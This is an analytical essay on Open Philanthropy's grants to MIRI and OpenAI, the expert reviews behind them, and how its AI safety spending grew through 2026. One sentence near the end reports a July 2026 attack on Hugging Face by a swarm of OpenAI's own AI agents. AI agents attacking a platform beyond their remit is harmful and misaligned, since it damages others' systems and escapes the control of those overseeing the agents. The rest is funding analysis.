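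Another reader argued that Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would eventually meet many of the same difficulties. He thought logical inductors, for example, had reliability problems like those of machine learning. The same reader pointed out that all four technical advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it as a route to safe AI. Two of them worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had supported that year, apparently without consulting comparable critics. Another commenter answered that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach, and that few people outside the institute knew its work better. That answers the charge of ignorance, but four people from one field may share its assumptions, and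 the relevance of MIRI's research depended on whether machine learning would lead to advanced AI.

### What reviewers can judge

The review of the paper on delays shows that expert reviewers are good at finding errors and overlooked literature. They were less consistent in judging how difficult the work was. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. An adviser could imagine that the form of convergence the paper proved made the problem harder, but couldn't tell from the paper why that form was needed.

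Difficulty is also an odd measure of this research. Yudkowsky wrote before the review that complicated proofs were a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". He expected the useful ideas to be so simple that a reviewer would think anyone could have had them, though finding them might take years. This is a fair argument against grading by difficulty, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because a trivial idea would also look obvious to reviewers. The reviewers' objection was broader than difficulty, since they doubted that the papers explained much about reasoning with limited time, which was MIRI's goal for them.

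The papers' relevance depended on forecasts about AI that reading the papers could not settle. Both advisers whose reviews of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* appeared in the collection expected practical AI to avoid the problem it addressed, and a better paper would hardly have changed that expectation. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs. The other thought it about as promising as other safety proposals.

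Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI's agenda "in comparison with other research directions", but it published no similar reviews of those directions. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review*, a guide for donors, called the verdict on MIRI "somewhat equivocal" and criticised Open Philanthropy for not trying to compare giving to MIRI with giving elsewhere. Nine reviews of Berkeley's papers, using the same review form, would have made the comparison much easier to trust.

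### The judgements ten years later

The finding of limited progress now looks premature. The reviewers had judged two intermediate steps separately, before anyone outside MIRI had seen the result that combined them. The full paper on logical induction became available a few months later, and one favourable review of it helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support the following year.

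The doubts about relevance have held up better. Deep learning produced today's leading AI systems, and none of them is known to depend on logical induction or any other result from Agent Foundations. Soares hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, but so far it has not. AI companies train models on people's judgements, which is close to the approach Dewey favoured. A commenter on his essay suggested testing MIRI's theory on AlphaGo, which judges unfinished games by guessing the result of a calculation too long to complete. The Berkeley centre's researchers later helped to find failures in Go programs without using MIRI's theory.

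Soares was right that companies would build powerful systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. In 2016 people disagreed about whether this makes safety as hard as he feared, and they still do. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for MIRI's approach to reduce confusion in the debate.

The advisers also believed that safety research works best when done alongside the most advanced machine learning. In *What just happened?* (2026), the researcher Richard Ngo argues that people who worked this way played a major part in making AI more powerful, and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. The 2016 review form had no question about this risk. If Ngo is right, the risk counts much more against the research the advisers preferred than against Agent Foundations, which was too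 far from working systems to speed them up.

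## The MIRI grants of 2016 and 2017

The reviewers in 2016 judged only MIRI's research. Most found it unimpressive, and the technical advisers doubted that it would do much to reduce AI risk. Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky had to decide whether to fund the institute as a whole. They saw several points in its favour that had little to do with the papers, and they recommended a grant of $500,000.

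### MIRI's finances and the larger grant it did not get

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income, and was operating on about $2 million a year by the time of the grant. Because it had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, enough for more than a year, and expected another $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors in 2016, new money would pay for growth.

Nate Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising once MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. He would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and MIRI hoped to spend $5 million on these prizes.

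Staff considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of the gap and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. They decided against it, mainly because of their doubts about Agent Foundations. They thought they could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 with a strong chance of renewal the next year.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* lists the money as general support, so MIRI could spend it on the work the reviewers had just criticised. MIRI said it would use the grant for Agent Foundations and a newer machine learning agenda. The grant was the largest MIRI had received, although one earlier donation had been larger.

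### The reasons for giving anything

Staff doubted their own verdict on MIRI because hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess a group that had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and because Paul Christiano was relatively optimistic about it. MIRI was also less likely than other research groups to attract traditional funders.

The research might have been more or less useful than it looked, but underestimating it was the more serious error. If it proved useless, only the grant would be lost, whereas essential research could be worth far more. The same argument supports funding any group whose work outsiders can't follow, so Open Philanthropy needed another reason to expect more from MIRI than from other obscure groups. MIRI's early start on the problem is a fairly good one. Staff also said they were unlikely to keep renewing the grant two or three years later without a stronger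 case for the research.

Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number of people doing careful technical work on AI safety. It guessed that MIRI generally did not draw them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. The effect was probably small. If $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six researchers, $500,000 would have paid for one or two.

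MIRI's staff also gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and were pessimistic about finding safety measures that would work in general. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, which drew on the exchange with Open Philanthropy, MIRI argued that aligning AI with human interests could easily be many times harder than building it. Open Philanthropy thought the field needed some people who would look for ways the standard approaches could go wrong. That is a good reason to fund pessimists, but MIRI's staff were mostly working on logical uncertainty. A grant for finding faults in the standard approaches would have fitted the argument better.

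Staff also hoped that the research would improve. MIRI had done technical research full time only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly recent hires. MIRI considered logical induction, its new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, more impressive than its earlier work. In May 2016 it had announced that it would also spend a significant fraction of its time on safe systems descended from current machine learning. Staff thought they might rate that work more highly, though they worried that MIRI would have less to offer in a field where many others already worked.

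The hope of improvement was as much a reason to wait as to fund MIRI. MIRI had more than a year's funding in reserve and would have finished writing up logical induction anyway, so Open Philanthropy could have read the paper before deciding.

The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some reward for stating the value alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the problem from as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were paying attention then. Rewarding past work may encourage people to take up unpopular problems if they expect funders to notice eventually. The difficulty is that the money would pay mainly for mathematics, whereas until 2013 MIRI mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit.

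Staff also thought MIRI had a good chance of doing good in ways they could not predict, because it had done so before. It had given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students. Both were by then Open Philanthropy grantees. Staff added that MIRI shared their values, especially on effective altruism, and could use money immediately. An applicant's agreement with the funder is weak evidence that its work is good, and here the agreement came from the community that had shaped Karnofsky's view of AI.

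The last reason for the grant was to pay MIRI for its time. GiveWell sometimes gave charities a "participation grant" for taking part in an evaluation. MIRI's senior staff had put in several times as much effort as those charities usually did, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more of their time. Paying for it was fair, and a charity is more likely to agree to a frank public review if it knows that a bad result won't leave it with nothing. Open Philanthropy's staff said this reason would not justify the full $500,000, but they did not say how much it would justify.

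Most of these reasons would have applied whatever the reviews found. The review seems to have affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one.

### Reservations about MIRI's conduct

Open Philanthropy's biggest reservation was that, after a great deal of effort, it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research, which was the organisation's main activity. MIRI also had little contact with mainstream academia, and staff saw it as a problem that only one of its researchers, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

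Staff believed MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". They thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. They also mentioned unprofessional behaviour that carried similar risks, and expected more harm of this kind.

This objection deserves more weight than the rest because it concerns damage to other people's work, whereas a weak paper on logic wastes little beyond its writers' salaries. If MIRI put off capable researchers, it worked against the Berkeley centre, which Open Philanthropy was funding in the same month to make safety a normal part of machine learning. Staff gave no examples in the write-up, so a reader can't judge how serious any damage was. They planned to raise their concerns at some of their future meetings with MIRI,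 and a funder probably gets a better hearing than a critic who gives no money. But the unrestricted grant did not require MIRI to change its manner.

### Why $500,000

Staff chose the amount they felt would most accurately signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. They expected to give similar amounts to good academic researchers in the field, though not to the very best. They did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as those academics' research, but said its other contributions made up much of the difference.

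In an expected-value calculation, a funder would normally keep giving until the next dollar did more good elsewhere, whatever anyone else thought the total meant. But the signal matters if other donors copy the funder, and Open Philanthropy knew that many donors wanted its opinion of MIRI. A large grant could have led them to fund research that Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted. A critical write-up could also have driven donors away, and losing a quarter of the $2 million that MIRI hoped to raise elsewhere would have cancelled out the grant.

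MIRI's other donors don't seem to have left, since it raised enough from them the next year to qualify for a larger grant. Still, a sum of money is a crude way to express a mixed opinion. Someone who saw only the size of the grant might have concluded that Open Philanthropy thought the research moderately good, when it thought the research weak and the organisation valuable for other reasons. The long write-up explained this much better, so its readers didn't need to infer Open Philanthropy's opinion from the amount.

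Because Open Philanthropy used the amount as a signal, worry about appearances could keep a grant small. A later grant could be larger once that worry faded, even if nobody had learned anything new about the research.

### The $3.75 million grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, again for general support. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would stay independent and not collapse if one funder left. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half, and Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use it well and find matching support.

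Fourteen months earlier, Open Philanthropy had decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. The new grant was slightly smaller per year but larger in total, and it provided more per year than the grant that launched the Berkeley centre.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the grant. The first is a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisers considered the researcher outstanding, as did the machine-learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with all these qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. Staff would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, but they thought this one significant alongside MIRI's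 other merits.

Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach, because by then it had made several more AI grants, including a much larger one to OpenAI.

The advisers remained unconvinced, and on balance their opinions and arguments still left staff sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But the staff wrote that they now had a much stronger case for thinking that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

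### Had MIRI met the conditions?

In 2016 staff had said that a renewal the next year was likely, so the second grant needed no special justification. They had planned a more thorough reassessment after two years and had listed what MIRI would probably need to show by then: a stronger and more easily evaluated case that its research was relevant, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or new good effects of some other kind. Any one of these might be enough.

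The machine-learning agenda doesn't seem to have produced what staff had hoped for, and they cited no results from it in 2017. Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that MIRI's research priorities had shifted somewhat as four full-time researchers arrived and Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left. MIRI had lost the one person whose machine-learning experience staff had singled out.

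The new review strengthened the case for the research, but perhaps not in the way the staff had asked for. They had wanted clearer evidence that solving the problems MIRI worked on would make advanced AI safer. An expert can think logical induction is excellent work without thinking it will help with this, and the advisers' remaining scepticism suggests they still doubted the connection. Staff introduced the review mainly as an answer to their earlier difficulty in judging technical quality.

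The conditions were loose, but the timing matters more than their wording. The promised reassessment was due in about August 2018. By committing money until 2020, Open Philanthropy gave up its best chance to use the reassessment to decide whether to continue.

### One favourable review against many

The 2017 decision is easy to defend under hits-based giving, because Open Philanthropy did not need to believe that MIRI would probably succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success would be worth $500 million to the world. If the chance of success is 0.5%, the research is worth $2.5 million on average, which is less than the grant. If the chance is 2%, it is worth $10 million, which is more. The research would probably fail in either case, but the grant would be justified only in the second.

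The average opinion is therefore a poor guide to a long shot. Most experts may dismiss a project with a small chance of being very important, even if a few admire it, while lukewarm reviewers may all agree that a lesser idea is competent and harmless. Karnofsky had written that he would be worried if no expert agreed with him, and now one did. The new reviewer also did not contradict the outsiders of 2016, because they had never seen logical induction.

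The case against is about how Open Philanthropy came by this opinion. Enthusiasm from one respected researcher whom staff had chosen in advance would have been strong evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if many capable people saw the paper and staff heard most from the one who loved it. In an invented example, a researcher has a 5% chance of being very enthusiastic about unimportant work and a 30% chance of being very enthusiastic about important work. One enthusiastic review then multiplies the odds that the work is important by six. With twenty such researchers, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic is about 64% for unimportant work and nearly 100% for important work, so finding one enthusiast multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

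Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked, name the reviewer or quote the review. In 2016 it had published nine reviews, several of them harsh, so readers could see the reasoning. For the 2017 grant, they had to trust the staff's description of the piece of evidence that had changed most.

The two rounds of reviews also had lopsided effects on funding. In 2016 eight outsiders and four advisers helped reduce the grant from a possible $1.5 million a year to $500,000. In 2017 Open Philanthropy restored $750,000 of that $1 million difference because of one reviewer and less concern about appearances.

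On the published evidence, continuing to support MIRI was reasonable, but the size and length of the new grant were harder to justify. The review was encouraging, but the full paper on logical induction had been available for a year, and staff could have sent it to several more outsiders under the same rules as before. That would have cost very little compared with $3.75 million. The fading worry about signalling probably explains a good part of the increase, but it was not evidence about MIRI's work.

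### Grants by committee

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy supplemented its 2017 grant to MIRI with another general grant, which came to $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* names no individual investigator.

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from several organisations, met to discuss them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving part of it. Each grant amount was the average of the members' votes.

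Averaging gives a minority more influence than an ordinary vote would. If four members wanted to give MIRI nothing and one wanted to give it $5 million, MIRI would get $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgement, in keeping with hits-based giving. It also hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic.

Staff said they needed a committee because they found it hard to decide how much these organisations should get, and to understand each one well enough to oversee it properly given how much of its money they were providing. They also thought some individual donors wrongly believed that staff had investigated the organisations more deeply than they had. This admission is striking in MIRI's case, since few grantees can have been examined more closely than it was in 2016. By 2019 staff said only that they saw the pros and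 cons of supporting MIRI much as they had in past write-ups. They don't appear to have published the thorough reassessment they had planned.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a separate $150,000 for a retraining programme that paid programmers to leave their jobs for three to six months and prepare to work on AI safety.

The committee also set the size of the largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, in 2020. Open Philanthropy again said that its view of the pros and cons had hardly changed. Good Ventures' share was $6,243,750, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders provided the money.

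| Award | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | To signal limited support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | About half of MIRI's expected budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |

The four grants add up to about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money would provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That share was above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half, and the amount was nearly nine times the annual rate of 2016.

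Most of the ninefold growth in funding came from MIRI's plans, as its expected budget had risen from about $2 million a year to about $7 million. The published case for MIRI had not strengthened nearly as much. A funder that aims to cover a certain share of a budget will pay more whenever the organisation decides to spend more, whether or not the research is going well. Matching money from other donors provides some check, but those donors may be following the large funder.

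### MIRI after the grants

The 2020 grant appears to have been Open Philanthropy's last general grant to MIRI, and the committee ended in February 2022. MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. According to MIRI (2025), the organisation focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligence.

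MIRI explained the change in 2024. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed it, agreeing that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problems of alignment fast enough and concluding that someone had to slow AI down. The advisers had raised a similar doubt about Agent Foundations in 2016, but thought other research would do better. MIRI now thinks no existing research is adequate, and argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's will kill everyone on Earth. If that is right, MIRI's own two decades of work did not supply the missing knowledge.

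Some of the Agent Foundations researchers have continued their work elsewhere. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant in these efforts said that several former MIRI members had sought joint funding as a network called AFFINE but had received relatively little, and that the subject still had no institutional home. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had expected MIRI's kind of research to attract less traditional funding than other kinds. The comment suggests that this research is still hard to fund, even though the field now has much more money.

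Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI said that journalists often either praised the book highly or dismissed it, and that members of Congress had told it the book had affected their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reported that one representative had held up the book in Congress in January 2026. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

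This is probably the best support for the staff's 2016 expectation that MIRI would have influence in ways they couldn't foresee. It draws on the skill they credited MIRI with, explaining a danger to people who haven't yet thought about it. It also makes MIRI's way of communicating, which worried them, matter much more than it did when MIRI mainly published mathematics. Whether the influence is good depends on whether MIRI is right that governments must stop superintelligence. Most of the evidence that officials are listening comes from MIRI.

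In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, the fundraiser and these two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

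Moskovitz's $10 million gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended to MIRI. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. But MIRI credited the gift to Moskovitz personally, and did not say why he gave it or whether Coefficient Giving had advised him. Donors who want to compare MIRI's current work with the alternatives have nothing like the 2016 write-up to consult.

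Before these gifts, MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, roughly four times its budget when Open Philanthropy first supported it. It planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on how governments could monitor and halt the development of superintelligence. It has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. In late 2025 it was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research.

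## How the early commitments shaped later grantmaking

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that worked mostly on advancing AI. The grant was about twice as large as MIRI's four general grants combined, and it made MIRI's 2017 award look less like a special endorsement. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

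### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a general support grant. Staff wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that they expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. They wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Relying largely on their technical advisers, they thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. They expected that safety research at such a laboratory would gain legitimacy and that people who wanted to do it would have better careers.

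Karnofsky's forecast helped justify the size of the OpenAI grant. If transformative AI came within 20 years, staff thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. Working closely with OpenAI would let them react to many possible situations, which they valued more than backing any one line of research.

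When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI broadly as a way to reduce the risks. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 its staff knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for work on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

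Two of the technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships at the end of its write-up, five months before it announced that it no longer wrote publicly about such relationships. Staff had also talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations but didn't report their views, so readers had no independent opinion to compare with the advisers'.

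Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the grant. He thought this was approval, because Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety venture. He also said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which agrees with the yearly totals.

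Hoffman's premise about the money is doubtful, because OpenAI spent around $30 million in 2017 and $10 million would have covered about a third of that. His point about approval is stronger. Seven months earlier, staff had kept MIRI's grant small so that nobody would mistake it for a full endorsement. They then gave sixty times as much to an organisation whose main work was making AI more capable, and said little about how others might interpret the amount.

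OpenAI may not have given Open Philanthropy a board seat in exchange for its grant. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled that the attitude of Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was closer to "would you like to join in on this?" If so, a smaller grant might have brought the same influence. Another participant noted that it is hard to establish what any single director has changed.

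Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the risks. It doesn't appear to have published the answers, and it did not renew the grant. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. That year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, and her brother Dario launched the AI company Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Helen Toner, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within a week, and she then left the board.

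Staff were right that OpenAI would become extremely important, but they had much less reason to think that a director could steer it. Karnofsky later defended the board seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early time. That may be true, but nobody has shown publicly which decisions the seat affected.

### Professors and doctoral students

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.3 million over four years for work by Percy Liang and his students at Stanford, and about $1.45 million for work by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley. All three researchers were established in machine learning. Together with the $2.4 million for the Montreal institute, these grants came to about a sixth of the money for OpenAI.

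In 2018 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship that funded doctoral students in machine learning, much as Karnofsky had proposed two years earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists classes from 2018 to 2022. The four classes from 2019 onwards together received about $7.5 million, less than one year's funding under the OpenAI grant. Fellowships are a cheap way to interest good students in a subject, but some of the recipients, like some of the Berkeley centre's graduates, would probably have worked on safety anyway.

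### How much went to AI

Open Philanthropy's reviews cover the first years, and outsiders have estimated much of the later spending. Longterm Wiki puts AI safety grants since 2014 at about $336 million, 12% of the funder's total, with roughly $46 million in 2023. If the $336 million runs only through 2023, grants averaged about $48 million a year from 2018 to 2022. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outsider's digest of the field's donors, estimates $400 million for 2025 based on the funder's public grants and forecasts $1 billion for 2026.

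| Year | AI grants | Approximate share of all giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million, the first grant | Small |
| 2016 | $11 million | A tenth |
| 2017 | $40 million, including $30 million to OpenAI | 42% of the four main causes |
| 2018–2022 | $48 million a year on average | Not known |
| 2023 | $46 million | 6% |
| 2024 | $46 million for technical research alone | 7% for technical research alone |
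| 2025 | $400 million, including $157 million for technical research | 40% |
| 2026 | $1 billion expected | Up to half |

Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* gives the 2023 total of over $750 million. The technical figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Alexander Berger also reported that total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion.

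Outsiders' estimates may be inaccurate. Longterm Wiki's $46 million for 2023 matches the funder's figure for technical research in 2024, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place. A reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) noted that the public database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks, in which case the $400 million estimate would be too low.

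The 2026 figures are inconsistent. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year. It has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, which it described as a one-off surge. Another $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for farm animals, housing or science. Either the AI figure is too high, it includes money for later years, or the total will exceed $2 billion.

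Despite these doubts, the rough pattern is clear. AI spending rose to about $40 million in 2017, stayed near that level for years while the rest of the budget grew, and then jumped. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an outside analysis, fitted a straight line to 107 early grants and projected $105 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. Estimated spending for 2025 is about three times that after adjusting for inflation. The early commitments kept the programme going but didn't put it on a path to today's budget.

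### Staff time

In 2016 Karnofsky mainly committed senior staff time, and some of the people who learned the subject then still run the work. A funder that started in 2023 could not have quickly hired people with their experience. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasts in 2016, later built the funder's AI governance and policy team. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its work on global catastrophic risks credited him, Claire Zabel and Andrew Snyder-Beattie with years of prescient work on these problems. Zabel now leads preparations for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon.

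Most of the people who handled the first grants have left. Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead had gone by 2021, and Karnofsky left in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who had studied the long-term course of AI for the funder, left in 2025. Berger, who now runs the organisation alone, spent most of his career there on global health. He wrote in his 2025 letter that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. The largest increase in AI spending has therefore come under a chief executive who did not share the original enthusiasm. This is evidence against attributing the later budget to Karnofsky personally, and it suggests that Berger found the accumulated case for the work convincing.

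The shortage of staff also helps to explain the years of flat spending. Berger acknowledged that the technical team had been slow to start before 2025. That year it published a detailed request for proposals, simplified its approval process and made more than 200 grants, which raised technical spending from $46 million to $157 million. Similar changes in earlier years might have let the funder grow faster, although there would have been fewer good researchers to fund.

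The 2016 judgement that staff time mattered more than money has held up, but the funder acted on it slowly. People who can choose grants are still scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff expected a new colleague to direct over $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. In 2017, one full-time officer and three part-time colleagues had directed about $40 million, three-quarters of it in a single grant. Berger plans to hire about 70 people across the whole organisation in 2026.

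### The advisers who built laboratories

Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the four technical advisers, became co-founders of Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. By then Moskovitz and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large return to philanthropy and avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

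These ties may affect the funder's income more than they affected its past grants. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming each founder held 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money.

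There is less evidence that the friendships steered grants towards the laboratories. OpenAI is the only laboratory that received anything like the 2017 grant, and the funder has since mostly funded universities, nonprofits and policy groups, some of which examine the companies. One is Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help analyse a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, by a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Smith. Berger also rejected the impression that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said that Anthropic's future donors were "just a bunch of individuals".

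Giving up the personal profit on the Anthropic stake removes one conflict of interest, but another remains if the returns pay for grants. The philanthropy then has more to spend when Anthropic succeeds, while its staff fund safety researchers and advocates of rules that might limit Anthropic's growth. There is no obvious sign that this has distorted a grant, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

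### Funding people and centres

Open Philanthropy continued to fund people it trusted, as it had at Berkeley. In January 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University led by Jason Matheny, a former government research director. When Matheny later took over the RAND Corporation, Open Philanthropy recorded a $6 million gift to be spent at his discretion, which he gave to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

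The funder's favourite example is a smaller grant, the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to a summer programme that began as a side project of students connected with a Stanford group. The programme, now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), trains people for careers in AI safety. It started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 scholars several times a year, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

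Berger presents this as evidence that early bets compound. It is good evidence that a small grant can help start an institution, which is harder to do once a field is crowded. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from MATS itself and such a selective programme can choose people who would have entered the field anyway. Berger also chose the example himself, and disclosed in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The grant long predates her job, but readers should know about the connection, as they knew about Karnofsky's friendships.

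Open Philanthropy's preference for funding people and centres didn't come only from its AI programme. It hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal work when he was a couple of years out of law school, and Berger made small early grants to groups campaigning for more housing, some of which grew into a national movement. The presence of the same habits in unrelated causes suggests that they came from hits-based giving more than from any decision about AI. In the technical programme's 2025 expansion, staff instead named research directions and asked for applications.

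This year Coefficient Giving returned to the older approach in a more ambitious form with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start AI safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns". Berger thinks creating organisations takes far more staff effort per dollar at first but can produce much better results later. Similar reasoning lay behind the Berkeley centre, though in 2016 the funder supported a professor who already had a plan.

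### The forecast and the sense of urgency

The forecast mattered for the OpenAI grant, whose justification refers to the 20-year period. It also shaped how Dewey's team judged other projects. Berger still gives the 2016 argument when he explains why Open Philanthropy entered the field. He told Smith, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention."

Open Philanthropy's own forecasts do a poor job of explaining its later AI spending. Cotra's estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from about 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022, but the AI budget seems to have been no larger in 2023 than the average of the years before. Open Philanthropy may have been short of staff or good projects, or the people who set the budget may not have believed the forecasters.

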